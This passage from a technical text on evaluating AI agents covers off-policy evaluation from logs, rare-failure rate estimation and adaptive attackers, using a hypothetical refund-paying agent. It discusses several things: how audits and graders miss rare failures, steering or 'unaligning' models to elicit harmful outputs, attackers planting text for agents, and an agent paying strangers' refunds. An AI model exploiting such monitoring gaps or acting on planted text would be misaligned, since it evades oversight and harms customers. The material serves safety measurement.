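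Bottou and colleagues randomised ad thresholds at Bing more gently, with 95% of them between 0.52 and 1.74 times the usual level. They also ran the normal system on separate traffic to measure the effect of randomising. Randomising slightly increased the number of prominent ads and had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

Payment companies face a harder choice about running such experiments, because some of the charges they let through will be fraudulent. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* explains how Stripe can learn the outcomes of charges that its fraud model would normally block. The simplest way is to let a random 5% of those charges through.

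In Manapat's invented example, a model would block 100,000 of a million charges. The company lets 5,000 of these through, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each charge let through represents 20 that the model would block, so the model would have been right about 80,000 of its 100,000 blocks. Another 10,000 fraudulent charges scored too low to be blocked. The model would therefore catch 80,000 of the 90,000 fraudulent charges, or 89%.

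A better version varies the probability of letting a charge through with its risk score. Charges just above the blocking threshold get through fairly often, while the most suspicious get through perhaps once in 1,000 or 10,000 times. The company stores each charge's probability and later weights the charge by the inverse of that probability. Manapat suggests setting a monthly budget for the resulting fraud, for example $10,000, and spending it where the model is least certain.

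The refund shop could do the same with its fraud filter, but the filter stopped only 40 unchecked refunds. Releasing 5% of them would mean about two refunds, far too few to narrow the earlier range of 3.6% to 32%.

Adyen's *Control traffic* describes a similar practice with explicit limits. The payment company settles a very small random share of transactions regardless of their risk score. It excludes payments of €2,000 or more, payments it has refused several times in a row, and any that match a merchant's block list. These limits reduce possible losses but create a support blind spot, because the data can't show whether the risk rules make mistakes on large payments, where a mistake costs most.

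### What exploration costs in harm

The refund shop's deployed agent pays without an identity check in 0.1% of sessions. If the shop raised this share to 1% by choosing sessions at random, its estimate of the candidate's harm rate would become much more precise. The table shows the effect of raising the share over 100,000 sessions, with the candidate's true harm rate fixed at 0.5%.

| Unchecked share while logging | Expected harmful refunds | Standard error of the estimate |
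|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 | 0.22% |
| 1% | 50 | 0.07% |
| 10%, the same as the candidate | 500 | 0.02% |
| 100% | 5,000 | 0.007% |

The pattern follows from a simple approximation. If $B$ is the expected number of harmful refunds in the log and $V$ is the candidate's harm rate, then

$$
\text{standard error}\approx\frac{V}{\sqrt{B}}
$$

To get a standard error of a tenth of the true rate, the shop needs to record about 100 harmful refunds, however it randomises. Giving the candidate a tenth of the sessions would cause about as many harmful refunds as the second row and give about the same precision. The advantage of randomising the one choice is that the shop can then use the log to evaluate any candidate that differs only in how often it skips the check.

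Research on how to randomise efficiently mostly assumes that the outcome is something good. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, study recommendations on a streaming service. If the evaluator already knows the candidate's policy $\pi$ and each action's success rate $\mu$, they show that the most precise log takes each action in proportion to

$$
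\pi(a\mid x)\sqrt{\mu(x,a)}
$$

This rule favours popular recommendations, so users also get better recommendations during logging than the candidate would give them. If the outcome is harm, the same rule favours harmful actions. In the refund example, checked refunds never cause harm, so under this rule the agent would skip every check and cause ten times as many harmful refunds as releasing the candidate would (last row of the table).

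Douglas and colleagues show that choosing uniformly at random minimises the worst-case error when nothing is known about the candidate or the outcomes. If the shop chose this way, it would skip half its checks and expect 2,500 harmful refunds. A developer who measures harm should therefore set a limit on harm first, then look for the most informative log within that limit.

Exploration is easiest to justify when the losses are small and capped, and the company that chose to explore can repay them. If each of the 45 extra harmful refunds was for $38, the shop could compensate the victims for about $1,700. A hospital couldn't make up for deleted patient records this way if its agent erased them. *Virtual Control Group* (2022) notes that product or regulatory constraints often rule out control groups in systems that guard against financial abuse.

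The shop could get some of the same information without making harmful refunds by continuing to check every customer, storing the result of each check, and recording the candidate's shadow decisions. The earlier calculations assumed that the log showed only whether a check had run. With the results, the shop could count how many customers failed the check in the 10,000 sessions where the candidate would have paid without one. It would expect about 500 failures, and its estimate would be as precise as the one in the third row of the table. The check has to be accurate, though. If it caught only 90% of impostors, the estimate would be 0.45% instead of 0.5%.

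This works because the check reveals the missing outcome before any money moves. More generally, a developer can delay an action or make it reversible, for instance by holding a payment for a day or moving deleted files to a recovery folder. The delay has to be long enough to detect the harm.

A sandbox allows much freer exploration, since an agent can delete a copy of a database as often as the evaluator likes. It is good for learning what an action does to software, but it has no real customers.

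Human approval prevents some harm and records the agent's proposals, but it shares two of the log's problems. Outcomes are known only for approved proposals, and the reviewer may have relied on something the log lacks, such as a customer's tone on the phone. Recording reviewers' reasons helps, as does showing reviewers only what the log stores.

### When nobody stored the propensities

Many systems have already run for years without recording the probabilities behind their choices. In Meta's advertising system, several models, an auction and various business rules jointly decide which ad a person sees, so the probability of a particular ad may not even be well defined. Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IPS*, propose a method for such systems:

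1. Run every candidate in shadow mode to find out which ads it would choose.
2. Train a classifier to guess whether a given pairing of user and ad came from the deployed system or from one of the candidates.
3. Weight each logged pairing by how much more likely it is under the candidates than under the deployed system, according to the classifier.
4. Train a model on the weighted log to predict clicks, so that it is most accurate for the ads that the candidates would choose.
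5. Average its predictions over each candidate's choices.

The classifier can also show that many of a candidate's choices would have been very unlikely under the deployed system, which means the click model has little data about them. Malmir and colleagues derive a rule that uses the share of such choices to decide when a candidate needs a live A/B test. On both simulated and production traffic, weighting the log helped them pick better candidates.

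The method doesn't deal with confounding, because it assumes that the same user features and ad lead to the same expected outcome whichever system chose the ad. A classifier also can't detect a hidden reason that isn't reflected in the features.

### What an agent's log should hold

Recording a new agent's propensities as it acts is much easier than reconstructing them later. Full records contain private data, so a company may prefer to keep complete state for only a random sample of sessions and store each session's sampling probability. The fields below cover the methods described so far.

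| Field | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model, prompt, tools and surrounding software, plus sampling settings | Knowing which policy produced each action |
| Who or what chose this agent (user, router or random assignment), and the assignment probability | Separating an agent's quality from the difficulty of its tasks |
| The exact input to every model call, after any retrieval or shortening | Rerunning the decision and removing hidden reasons for it |
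| The actions available, the text the model wrote and the action the software carried out | Spotting differences between what the agent wrote and what happened |
| The probability of the executed action or its category, and a flag if it was randomised on purpose | Importance weighting, and estimates from randomised decisions alone |
| Every filter's or reviewer's decision, with its score or reason | Telling blocked actions apart from actions the agent never attempted |
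| Full tool results, including the results of safety checks, with references to saved copies of files and databases | Rebuilding the environment and finding outcomes without causing harm |
| Shadow decisions, with the candidate's version and a note that nobody carried them out | Counting where a candidate would differ |
| The outcome, when it became known and who or what graded it, with "unknown" separate from "no harm" | Allowing for complaints that arrive weeks or months later |
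| The reason for removing a session, or the probability of keeping it | Correcting for sessions missing from the dataset |

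## Failures too rare to appear in the log

Even a complete log of one million sessions will probably not contain a failure that occurs once in ten million. Evaluators can calculate an upper bound on how often an unseen failure happens, but the bound is often too high to be reassuring. Several recent methods are designed to estimate rates far below it, mostly by deliberately making the failure common and then correcting the estimate for that change.

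### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails in a share $p$ of its sessions, and the sessions are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ sessions is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$
(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}
$$

If an agent completes $n$ sessions without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were above $3/n$, at least one failure would have appeared more than 95% of the time. After 100,000 clean sessions, the upper bound is 3 in 100,000. The refund shop's deployed agent causes harm in 1 of 20,000 sessions, so a new agent would need about 60,000 clean sessions to show that it is no worse.

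The bound is less reassuring when the agent is about to serve many more people. If the true rate is 3 in 100,000, about 300 of the next ten million sessions will fail.

For a failure that occurs once in ten million sessions, the chance of at least one case in a log of one million is

$$
1-(1-10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx1-e^{-0.1}\approx9.5\%
$$

Williams and colleagues say that their deployment simulation would probably miss a failure that occurs about once in 10 million sessions. It would take about 30 million sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

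The rule also assumes that sessions are independent, which is rarely true in real logs. Suppose the 100,000 sessions came from 2,000 equally active business customers, and each customer's account setup made the agent either always fail or never fail. The log then holds only 2,000 independent observations, and the bound rises from 0.003% to 0.15%.

When two models both have no logged failures, the log also can't show which one fails less often. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a model fine-tuned to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information through timing. In 2,000 attempts each, the original and fine-tuned models will typically both produce no insecure code. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 0.15% for both, so the test can't show whether the fine-tuning helped. It took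 a few hundred thousand attempts in total to show that it had.

### OpenAI's detection threshold

To discover a kind of failure that nobody has thought of, an audit usually needs several examples. Before looking at GPT-5.4's real traffic, Williams and colleagues registered how common a new kind of misbehaviour would have to be for their audit to find it. They planned for three things:

- The audit would notice any new kind that occurred at least ten times in the sample of about 700,000 conversations.
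- There would be at most ten new kinds.
- The chance that any kind above the threshold fell short of ten occurrences should be at most 5%.

Dividing the 5% equally among ten kinds leaves 0.5% for each. The threshold $\theta_\star$ is therefore the rate at which

$$
\Pr\big[\text{Binomial}(700{,}000,\ \theta_\star)<10\big]=0.005
$$

A failure with an expected count of 20 has about a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times, so the detection threshold is about 20 in 700,000, or 0.00286%. The rule of three would give 0.0004% for the same sample. Requiring ten examples and allowing for ten kinds of failure therefore raises the lowest detectable rate about sevenfold.

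The audit found nothing new, but this supports the threshold only if the audit has perfect recall for anything that occurs ten times. It would have to detect an unfamiliar pattern that appears in only 1 of every 70,000 conversations. Williams and colleagues state this as an assumption, and their only evidence is the calculator-hacking case. If the audit detected only one occurrence in five and still needed ten detections, the threshold would rise to 0.014%.

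Even the original threshold allows many failures in absolute terms. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. If all of them went to one model, a failure with a rate just below the threshold would occur about 70,000 times a day.

### When false alarms outnumber failures

Known failures are easier to look for because a developer can write a grader for them. But a grader accurate enough for common failures can be useless for rare ones.

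Suppose 1 trace in 100,000 contains a certain failure, and a grader catches every real case but wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless traces. In a log of a million traces, it flags about 10 real failures and 1,000 harmless traces, so a reviewer who opens a flagged trace has about a 1% chance of finding a real failure.

In principle, the developer can subtract the false alarms. If the grader catches a share $s$ of real failures and flags a share $f$ of harmless traces, the true rate is

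$$
\theta=\frac{\text{flagged share}-f}{s-f}
$$

But the developer has to know $f$ very precisely. Suppose the developer runs the grader on 100,000 traces known to be harmless and gets 100 false alarms. Chance alone makes that count uncertain by about 10, or 10%. In the full log, 10% of the false alarms is 100 traces, ten times the number of real failures. Even if the developer knew $f$ exactly, the number of false alarms would vary by about 32 from one log to the next, so the developer couldn't use the calculation to distinguish a log with 10 failures from one with none.

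Adding a second grader helps if its mistakes differ from the first one's. If it clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps the real failures, about 10 false alarms and 10 failures remain, which a person can read in an afternoon. But two language models may well make the same mistakes. For example, both may flag a refund as unchecked because the customer's identity was checked in an earlier session that neither model was given.

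### Reviewing the traces that nobody flagged

Human review removes the false alarms but not the failures that the grader missed. To estimate those, reviewers also need to read a random sample of the unflagged traces. Stratified review divides the log into groups and reviews a known share of each. If group $g$ has $N_g$ traces, and reviewers read $n_g$ of them and find $h_g$ harmful ones, the estimated total is

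$$
\hat H=\sum_g\frac{N_g}{n_g}\,h_g
$$

Suppose the grader flags 1,000 of a million traces. Reviewers read all 1,000 and find 8 harmful ones. They also read a random sample of 10,000 from the other 999,000 and find none. The estimated total is 8, but by the rule of three, up to 0.03% of the unflagged traces could be harmful, which would be another 300 or so. A single harmful trace in the random sample would have added about 100 to the estimate.

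Reading more traces is a slow way to shrink that range. To show that the grader missed no more harmful traces than it caught, reviewers would have to read about 375,000 unflagged traces and find none harmful.

Facts in the log can lower the upper bound on missed failures without more reviews. Suppose the concern is harm done through tools, and 900,000 of the unflagged sessions never called a tool that can pay, send or delete anything. Reviewers can set those sessions aside unread. If they spread the same 10,000 reviews over the remaining 99,000 sessions and again find nothing, the bound falls from 300 to 30. This works only if the log reliably records every tool call.

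Reviewers could also focus on traces that were almost flagged. If they spend half their 10,000 reviews on the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged traces, they will probably find more failures, since the grader's scores carry some information. But that leaves only 5,000 reviews for the other 979,000 traces, and the upper bound on failures in that group is almost 600. The best plan for finding failures therefore differs from the best plan for showing that few remain.

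### Rare outputs and rare prompts

Review can find only failures that have already happened. To measure rarer ones, a developer has to produce them, and how to do so depends on why they are rare. Let $Q(x)$ be the probability that the agent fails when it receives prompt $x$, given the randomness in its own output. The overall failure rate is the average over prompts:

$$
\theta=\mathbb{E}_x[Q(x)]
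$$

A failure rate of one in ten million can arise in different ways. Every prompt might have a one-in-ten-million chance of causing the failure. The developer could then study the failure by resampling any logged prompt enough times. Alternatively, one prompt in ten million might cause the failure every time, while the others never do. A log of a million prompts would then have a 90% chance of containing no prompt that causes the failure. If so, resampling the logged prompts would never reveal the failure.

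Testing a model once per request can miss harmful responses that appear when its output is sampled many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 undisguised harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

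Some of those answers may be grading errors. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 refusal in 10,000 would produce at least one apparent failure for 63% of requests even if the model always refused. Olmo's much lower figure suggests the judge errs less often than that, but the increase for Llama could still be somewhat overstated.

### Making a rare output common

Taking 10,000 samples per prompt is too expensive for routine use, so Angell and colleagues sample from an altered model that fails more often:

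1. Compare the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, and take the difference between the averages.
2. Add a multiple of this difference to the activations while the model writes, which makes harmful answers more likely.
3. Keep the altered model close to the original, by blending the two models' word probabilities or by switching back to the original after the first few words.
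4. Choose the strength of these settings on a subset of prompts, so that the reweighted estimates vary as little as possible.
5. Sample from the altered model, and multiply each harmful answer by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the altered model's.

The last step is importance weighting again, except that the evaluator designs the model that produces the samples and can compute both probabilities exactly.

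Suppose the original model fails on a prompt once in 10,000 times and the altered one fails once in five. In 500 samples from the altered model, about 100 fail. In the ideal case, each failure has a weight of 0.0005, so the estimated failure rate of the original model is $100\times0.0005/500$, or 1 in 10,000. The same number of samples from the original model would usually contain no failures.

In tests on harmful requests, sycophancy and hallucination, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The direct estimates used 10,000 samples, so they can only confirm rates of about 1 in 10,000 or higher. The method also gives much lower estimates, such as a harm probability of $5\times10^{-12}$ for one request to Phi-4, which is too low to check by direct sampling.

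A reweighted estimate is most likely to go wrong when a model can fail in several ways. Suppose half of an agent's failures involve deleting a folder and half involve emailing it to a stranger. If the altered model almost always deletes the folder, the estimate will usually be about half the true rate. The observed weights will look stable because the emails, which would have had enormous weights, never occurred.

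Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, also note that the sample weights in their method can't be used to certify that a sample covers failures nobody has seen. They train the altered model by fine-tuning the original, with a penalty for moving too far from it. The training doesn't need examples of the failure, only a signal that tends to rise as the failure gets closer. For instance, if the failure is that an agent gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command, training could raise the probability of the delete command, which the failure requires.

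Yang and colleagues tested their method for estimating the probability of rare events on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million that were defined by the presence of certain tokens, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included. On GPT-2, 128 samples per estimate kept 95% of estimates within a factor of about 16 for an average event that rare. These results are impressive, but GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and the presence of a token is much simpler than most harmful actions.

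Reichherzer and colleagues exploit the fact that safety training leaves a record of what it suppressed. For every possible next token $u$ after a text $h$, they compare its probability under the original model, $p_M$, and under the fine-tuned one, $p_N$. They then push the model in the opposite direction:

$$
\log p_\alpha(u\mid h)=\log p_M(u\mid h)+\alpha\big[\log p_M(u\mid h)-\log p_N(u\mid h)\big]-\log Z_\alpha(h)
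$$

$Z_\alpha(h)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Setting $\alpha=-1$ gives the fine-tuned model, and $\alpha=0$ gives the original. In the secret-token example, the failure appeared in 124 of 1,024 attempts at $\alpha=4.5$. To estimate the real model's failure rate from such a batch, evaluators can reweight the failures, or estimate how fast the logarithm of the failure rate changes with $\alpha$ and extrapolate linearly back to the real model.

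Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rates. The method estimated rates as low as 1 in 100,000, using up to about 1,000 labelled attempts per estimate. Reweighting was more accurate when the failure took a single form. When the failure could take several forms, reweighting was sometimes far off and the extended line did better, which is consistent with the folder example. The approach suits failures that a known round of training made rarer. Reversing that training would presumably make a failure it introduced less common.

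Liu, Didier and colleagues use only the original model. Their method, Weighted Ensemble, generates many responses at once, pausing at intervals to copy partial responses that seem to be heading towards the failure and discard some of the ordinary ones, while keeping the total probability the same. If a promising partial response represents 1% of the total, the method can replace it with ten copies that represent 0.1% each. Each copy that ends in the failure then adds 0.1% to the failure's estimated probability.

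The estimate is unbiased no matter how the method picks its promising responses, but a poor choice makes it noisy. Liu, Didier and colleagues pick them using the model's internal activations. This should work for a toxic story, which tends to show early signs of turning toxic. It would help little with a failure that comes without warning, such as one wrong digit in an account number.

### Whether the artificial failures resemble the real ones

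Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, built a direct test of how well altered models reproduce real failures. They sampled 50 million responses from the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B to each of 20 prompts from public chats, then searched the billion responses for simple behaviours, such as profanity or a switch into Chinese. This gave them 21 tasks in which the behaviour's rate was known, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and plenty of genuine examples to compare with each method's output.

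No tested method produced faithful examples of the behaviour with little compute. Prompting or steering the model made the behaviour common using few runs, but the results remained far from the genuine distribution even with more compute. Fine-tuning on genuine examples eventually got closer, but it needed about a million model runs to match prompting and steering. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, finding each genuine example takes about 100,000 runs, which is the computation these methods are supposed to avoid.

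The benchmark included steering of the kind Angell and colleagues use, but not the three later methods. An unfaithful sampler can also give a correct estimate if the developer draws enough samples. Still, the results are a reason to check any reweighted estimate against direct sampling on failures common enough to count directly.

Agents make the problem harder. Angell and colleagues tested only single responses from models that don't reason first. They suggest extending their method to conversations by multiplying the importance weights from every turn and using a model to simulate the user. In off-policy evaluation, the same product became unmanageable over fifty steps, and testing an agent would also require simulated tools. Nearly all these methods also require access to a model's parameters or word probabilities, which is an obstacle for outside auditors.

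### From tested prompts to a larger deployment

Even a precise estimate of the risk from one prompt is a poor guide to the risk from similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million for a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but 19% for one rewording of it. A developer therefore needs to know how the risk varies across prompts, including the many that users haven't sent yet.

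Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this from the riskiest prompts in a small test. They measure $Q(x)$ for each prompt, which they call its elicitation probability. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for large $n$ it often follows a power law:

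$$
-\log Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-k}
$$

They estimate $C$ and $k$ from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, then extend the curve to a larger $n$.

Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a chance $Q$ of 1 in 1,000,000 of causing a failure, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a chance of 1 in 10,000. Then $-\log_{10} Q$ falls from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies it by two thirds.

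| Number of prompts | $-\log_{10}Q(n)$ | Failure probability of the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.00 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4.00 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1.7% |

The test would probably contain no failures, yet it forecasts a prompt that fails about once in 60 tries (1.7%). The forecast is sensitive to the data. If the second measurement had been 0.003% instead of 0.01%, the forecast failure rate would be about 0.3%.

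Jones and colleagues tested this kind of forecasting on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests per substance and used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some were very far off. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test requests had an average error of a factor of about 250. About a third of the new method's forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

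They also forecast the chance that a whole deployment produces at least one failure, with one response per prompt:

$$
1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-Q(x_i)\big)
$$

The chance of at least one failure across many prompts can be high even when no single prompt is risky. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Forecasts of this probability from 1,000 test prompts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

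*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) suggests combining such forecasts with better estimates for individual prompts. Angell and colleagues did this with their reworded requests. They used estimates for 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so most of the original requests probably had versions in both groups. The test therefore shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings, but it is weaker evidence that the method works for new topics.

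### Prompts that nobody has logged

These forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues don't study shifts in what people ask or adversaries who adapt to the model. To find failures that the log doesn't contain, an evaluator can define a distribution of prompts and search it.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to sample reliably, using language models of one, two and four layers. They drew each prompt's tokens independently from a simple distribution, such as hexadecimal digits or English words, and estimated how often the model's top choice for the next token would be one particular token. They ran about 4.3 billion prompts per distribution and model to find the true probabilities, which ranged from 1 in a billion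 to 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

One group of methods searched for prompts that favoured the target token and then reweighted the results. Another tried to work without such prompts. It recorded the model's activations on ordinary prompts, split each activation into two uncorrelated parts, and recombined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, enough for some to produce very rare outputs. Both groups beat direct sampling, and the search methods were generally more accurate.

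The search methods report zero when they find nothing, which is a serious weakness for safety work. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this often happened for the rarest outputs, while recombining activations tended to overestimate. They also note that Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that can handle estimates of zero and lets the evaluator decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. The best method depends on that decision, so a reviewer who most fears missing a catastrophe may prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

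Reweighting prompts requires a formula for how likely each prompt is, and nobody has one for real users. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) constructs an artificial distribution of prompts from another model's vocabulary. Its method, RareTrap, requires only the target model's answers. It finds the prompts with the most extreme responses, generates variations whose responses are at least as extreme, and repeats. If each of three rounds keeps the worst tenth, and half of the final group crosses the threshold for severity, the estimated probability of a severe response is $0.1^3\times0.5$, or 0.05%.

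RareTrap used as few as 200 evaluations to measure how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers. The probabilities changed considerably when Eshra and colleagues built the prompts from a different model's vocabulary. They say their results provide a common measure for comparing models but don't estimate how often such answers occur in deployment.

Some situations are missing from the log and from any distribution an evaluator is likely to write down. Suppose that in one of every 50,000 requests to the refund shop, the database has merged the customer's account with a stranger's, and the agent always pays the stranger. A test on 1,000 logged prompts has a 98% chance of including no merged account. The ten riskiest prompts would then all be ordinary requests, and a curve fitted to them would carry no information about merged accounts. Rewording those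 requests or altering the model wouldn't expose the failure, because it comes from the combination of the agent and the database. Someone at the shop has to know that accounts can merge, and then build a test case with a merged account.

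## Attackers who respond to the agent

The accidental merging of two customers' accounts turns up in about one request in 50,000 however the agent handles it, so a large enough random sample of sessions would reveal it. An attacker chooses inputs after trying out the agent and its defences, and keeps using the ones that work. Past frequency therefore predicts future attacks much less reliably than future accidents.

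### Average risk and worst-case risk

As before, let $Q(x)$ be the chance that the agent fails when it receives input $x$, and let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of inputs that an attacker could send. The average risk over logged requests and the worst-case risk are

$$
R_{\text{avg}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{log}}}[Q(x)],\qquad R_{\text{worst}}=\max_{x\in\mathcal{A}}Q(x)
$$

The set $\mathcal{A}$ includes text that an attacker plants in an email or web page for the agent to read later, so the attacker doesn't have to be a customer.

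A low average limits $Q(x)$ only for inputs that are common in the log. Each input contributes $P_{\text{log}}(x)\,Q(x)$ to the average, so

$$
Q(x)\le\frac{R_{\text{avg}}}{P_{\text{log}}(x)}
$$

If the average risk is 1 in 20,000, an input that makes up 1 in 1,000 requests can fail at most 5% of the time. For an input that makes up one in a million, the limit is 5,000%, which is useless because no probability exceeds 100%. For an input that never occurs in the log, there is no limit.

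Most attackers don't know the worst input, but they can search for it. An agent that fails against 1% of independent attacks has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100. An attacker who learns from each reply can have a higher chance of success.

### A message that no customer has sent

Suppose a certain message would lead the refund shop's agent to pay a stranger's refund half the time, but no customer has ever sent it. The shop's log of 100,000 sessions contains its usual five harmful refunds, a rate of 0.005%. The 95% upper bound on that rate is about 10.5 per 100,000.

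Next month the shop again has 100,000 ordinary sessions, but someone has found the message.

| Attack sessions that month | Expected harmful refunds | Share of all sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.005% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 55 | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 505 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 5,005 | 4.6% |

The model, prompt and tools are the same in every row. If attackers account for a share $\varepsilon$ of sessions and succeed with probability $q$, the harm rate is

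$$
(1-\varepsilon)\,R_{\text{avg}}+\varepsilon\,q
$$

The shop can estimate only $R_{\text{avg}}$ from its log. With 1,000 attack sessions, the harm rate is nearly fifty times the upper bound the shop calculated. The shop did the arithmetic correctly but assumed that next month's requests would come from the same distribution as the logged ones.

The harm rate also depends on how many honest customers write in. If twice as many did, 1,000 attack sessions would produce a harm rate of about 0.25%, but the thief would still collect 500 refunds, worth $19,000 at $38 each. The shop should therefore track the number of losses from attacks and the money lost, as well as the rate.

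### Giving past attacks more weight

If the shop's log already contains some attacks, it can sometimes forecast harm by counting them more heavily. Suppose 200 of the logged sessions came from one automated script that claims other people's refunds, and four of its attempts succeeded. If the shop expects 2,000 such attempts next month, each of these sessions gets a weight of 10, and the forecast is 40 harmful refunds. The 95% interval is wide, from about 11 to 100, because only four attempts succeeded. The method is still sound, because the script sends the same kind of message whatever the agent answers, so only the volume changes.

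The forecast depends on three things staying the same: the attackers' tools, what they can gain, and the agent's weaknesses.

Better tools make weaker attacks worthwhile. If a success pays $g$ and a try costs $c$, an attack is profitable when

$$
q\,g>c
$$

An attacker who spends $1 of labor on each attempt to get a $38 refund profits only if more than one attempt in 38 succeeds. If software cuts the cost to one cent, the attacker profits if more than one in 3,800 succeeds. A failure that an attacker can trigger once in 1,000 attempts therefore becomes profitable to exploit, even though the agent hasn't changed. A log recorded before the cost fell may contain no examples of that failure because nobody had a reason to try.

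A new payoff has a similar effect. When the shop starts selling gift cards, $g$ rises, and people who had ignored the shop may start attacking it. To weight the logged attacks correctly, the shop would need to know how many of these people will attack and what they will send.

The candidate agent may also have weaknesses that the deployed agent lacked. Suppose the candidate blocks every message in the script but complies with one outside it that the deployed agent always refused. Replaying the script against the candidate and weighting the results would forecast zero successful attacks, however large the weights. Attackers who gave up on the old agent can return to attack the new one, as customers came back when the shop began to accept returns without receipts.

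Reweighting requires knowing how often each request will occur. An adaptive attacker's requests depend on the new agent, so their future frequency is unknown. The shop can still calculate a worst case, as it did for gift-card requests. If attackers could make up 1% of next month's sessions, the upper bound on harm rises by about one percentage point, which is 200 times the logged harm rate.

### How fast attacks changed in autumn 2026

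Attack rates can change within weeks. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts still had not seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

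The NCSC's announcement, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, is about attackers who use AI agents built for security testing. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC found the exploited weaknesses were not new. The tools had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. Similarly, in the refund example, a lower cost per try makes an old weakness profitable to exploit.

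The NCSC also described the activity as noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warned that future tools might be stealthier. Logs are most likely to contain attacks that somebody noticed, so a shift towards stealth would make past attacks less representative of new ones, even if the total number of attacks stayed the same.

Companies in Japan must report leaks of personal data to a regulator within three to five days of discovering them. There were fewer than 200 reports a month from April to June and 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). There were 303 in September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

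| Period | Reports per day |
|---|---|
| April to June | Fewer than 7 |
| September | 10 |
| 1 to 16 October | 52 |

A forecast based on September would have been too low by a factor of five within about two weeks. But it is unclear how much of the increase is due to AI. *Double Trouble* reports that people think many of the breaches involved AI tools, but gives no measured share. Japan's police opened a nationwide investigation on 6 November, and an official said it would try to uncover the full scope of the incidents (*Japan Police Agency Launches Nationwide Data Breach Probe HQ*, 2026).

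The number of reports can also rise faster than the number of attacks, because one attack on a shared service can expose many companies. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a November attack on one provider that caused breaches affecting about 2,200 companies. But the regulator's figures exclude financial and telecommunications firms, so the true total could be higher.

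The British evidence therefore links the rise to AI but includes no count, and the Japanese count doesn't measure any link to AI. Both show how quickly attackers can change their behaviour, but they cover company computer systems in general and don't measure how often anyone attacks an AI agent.

### The Agent Incident Registry

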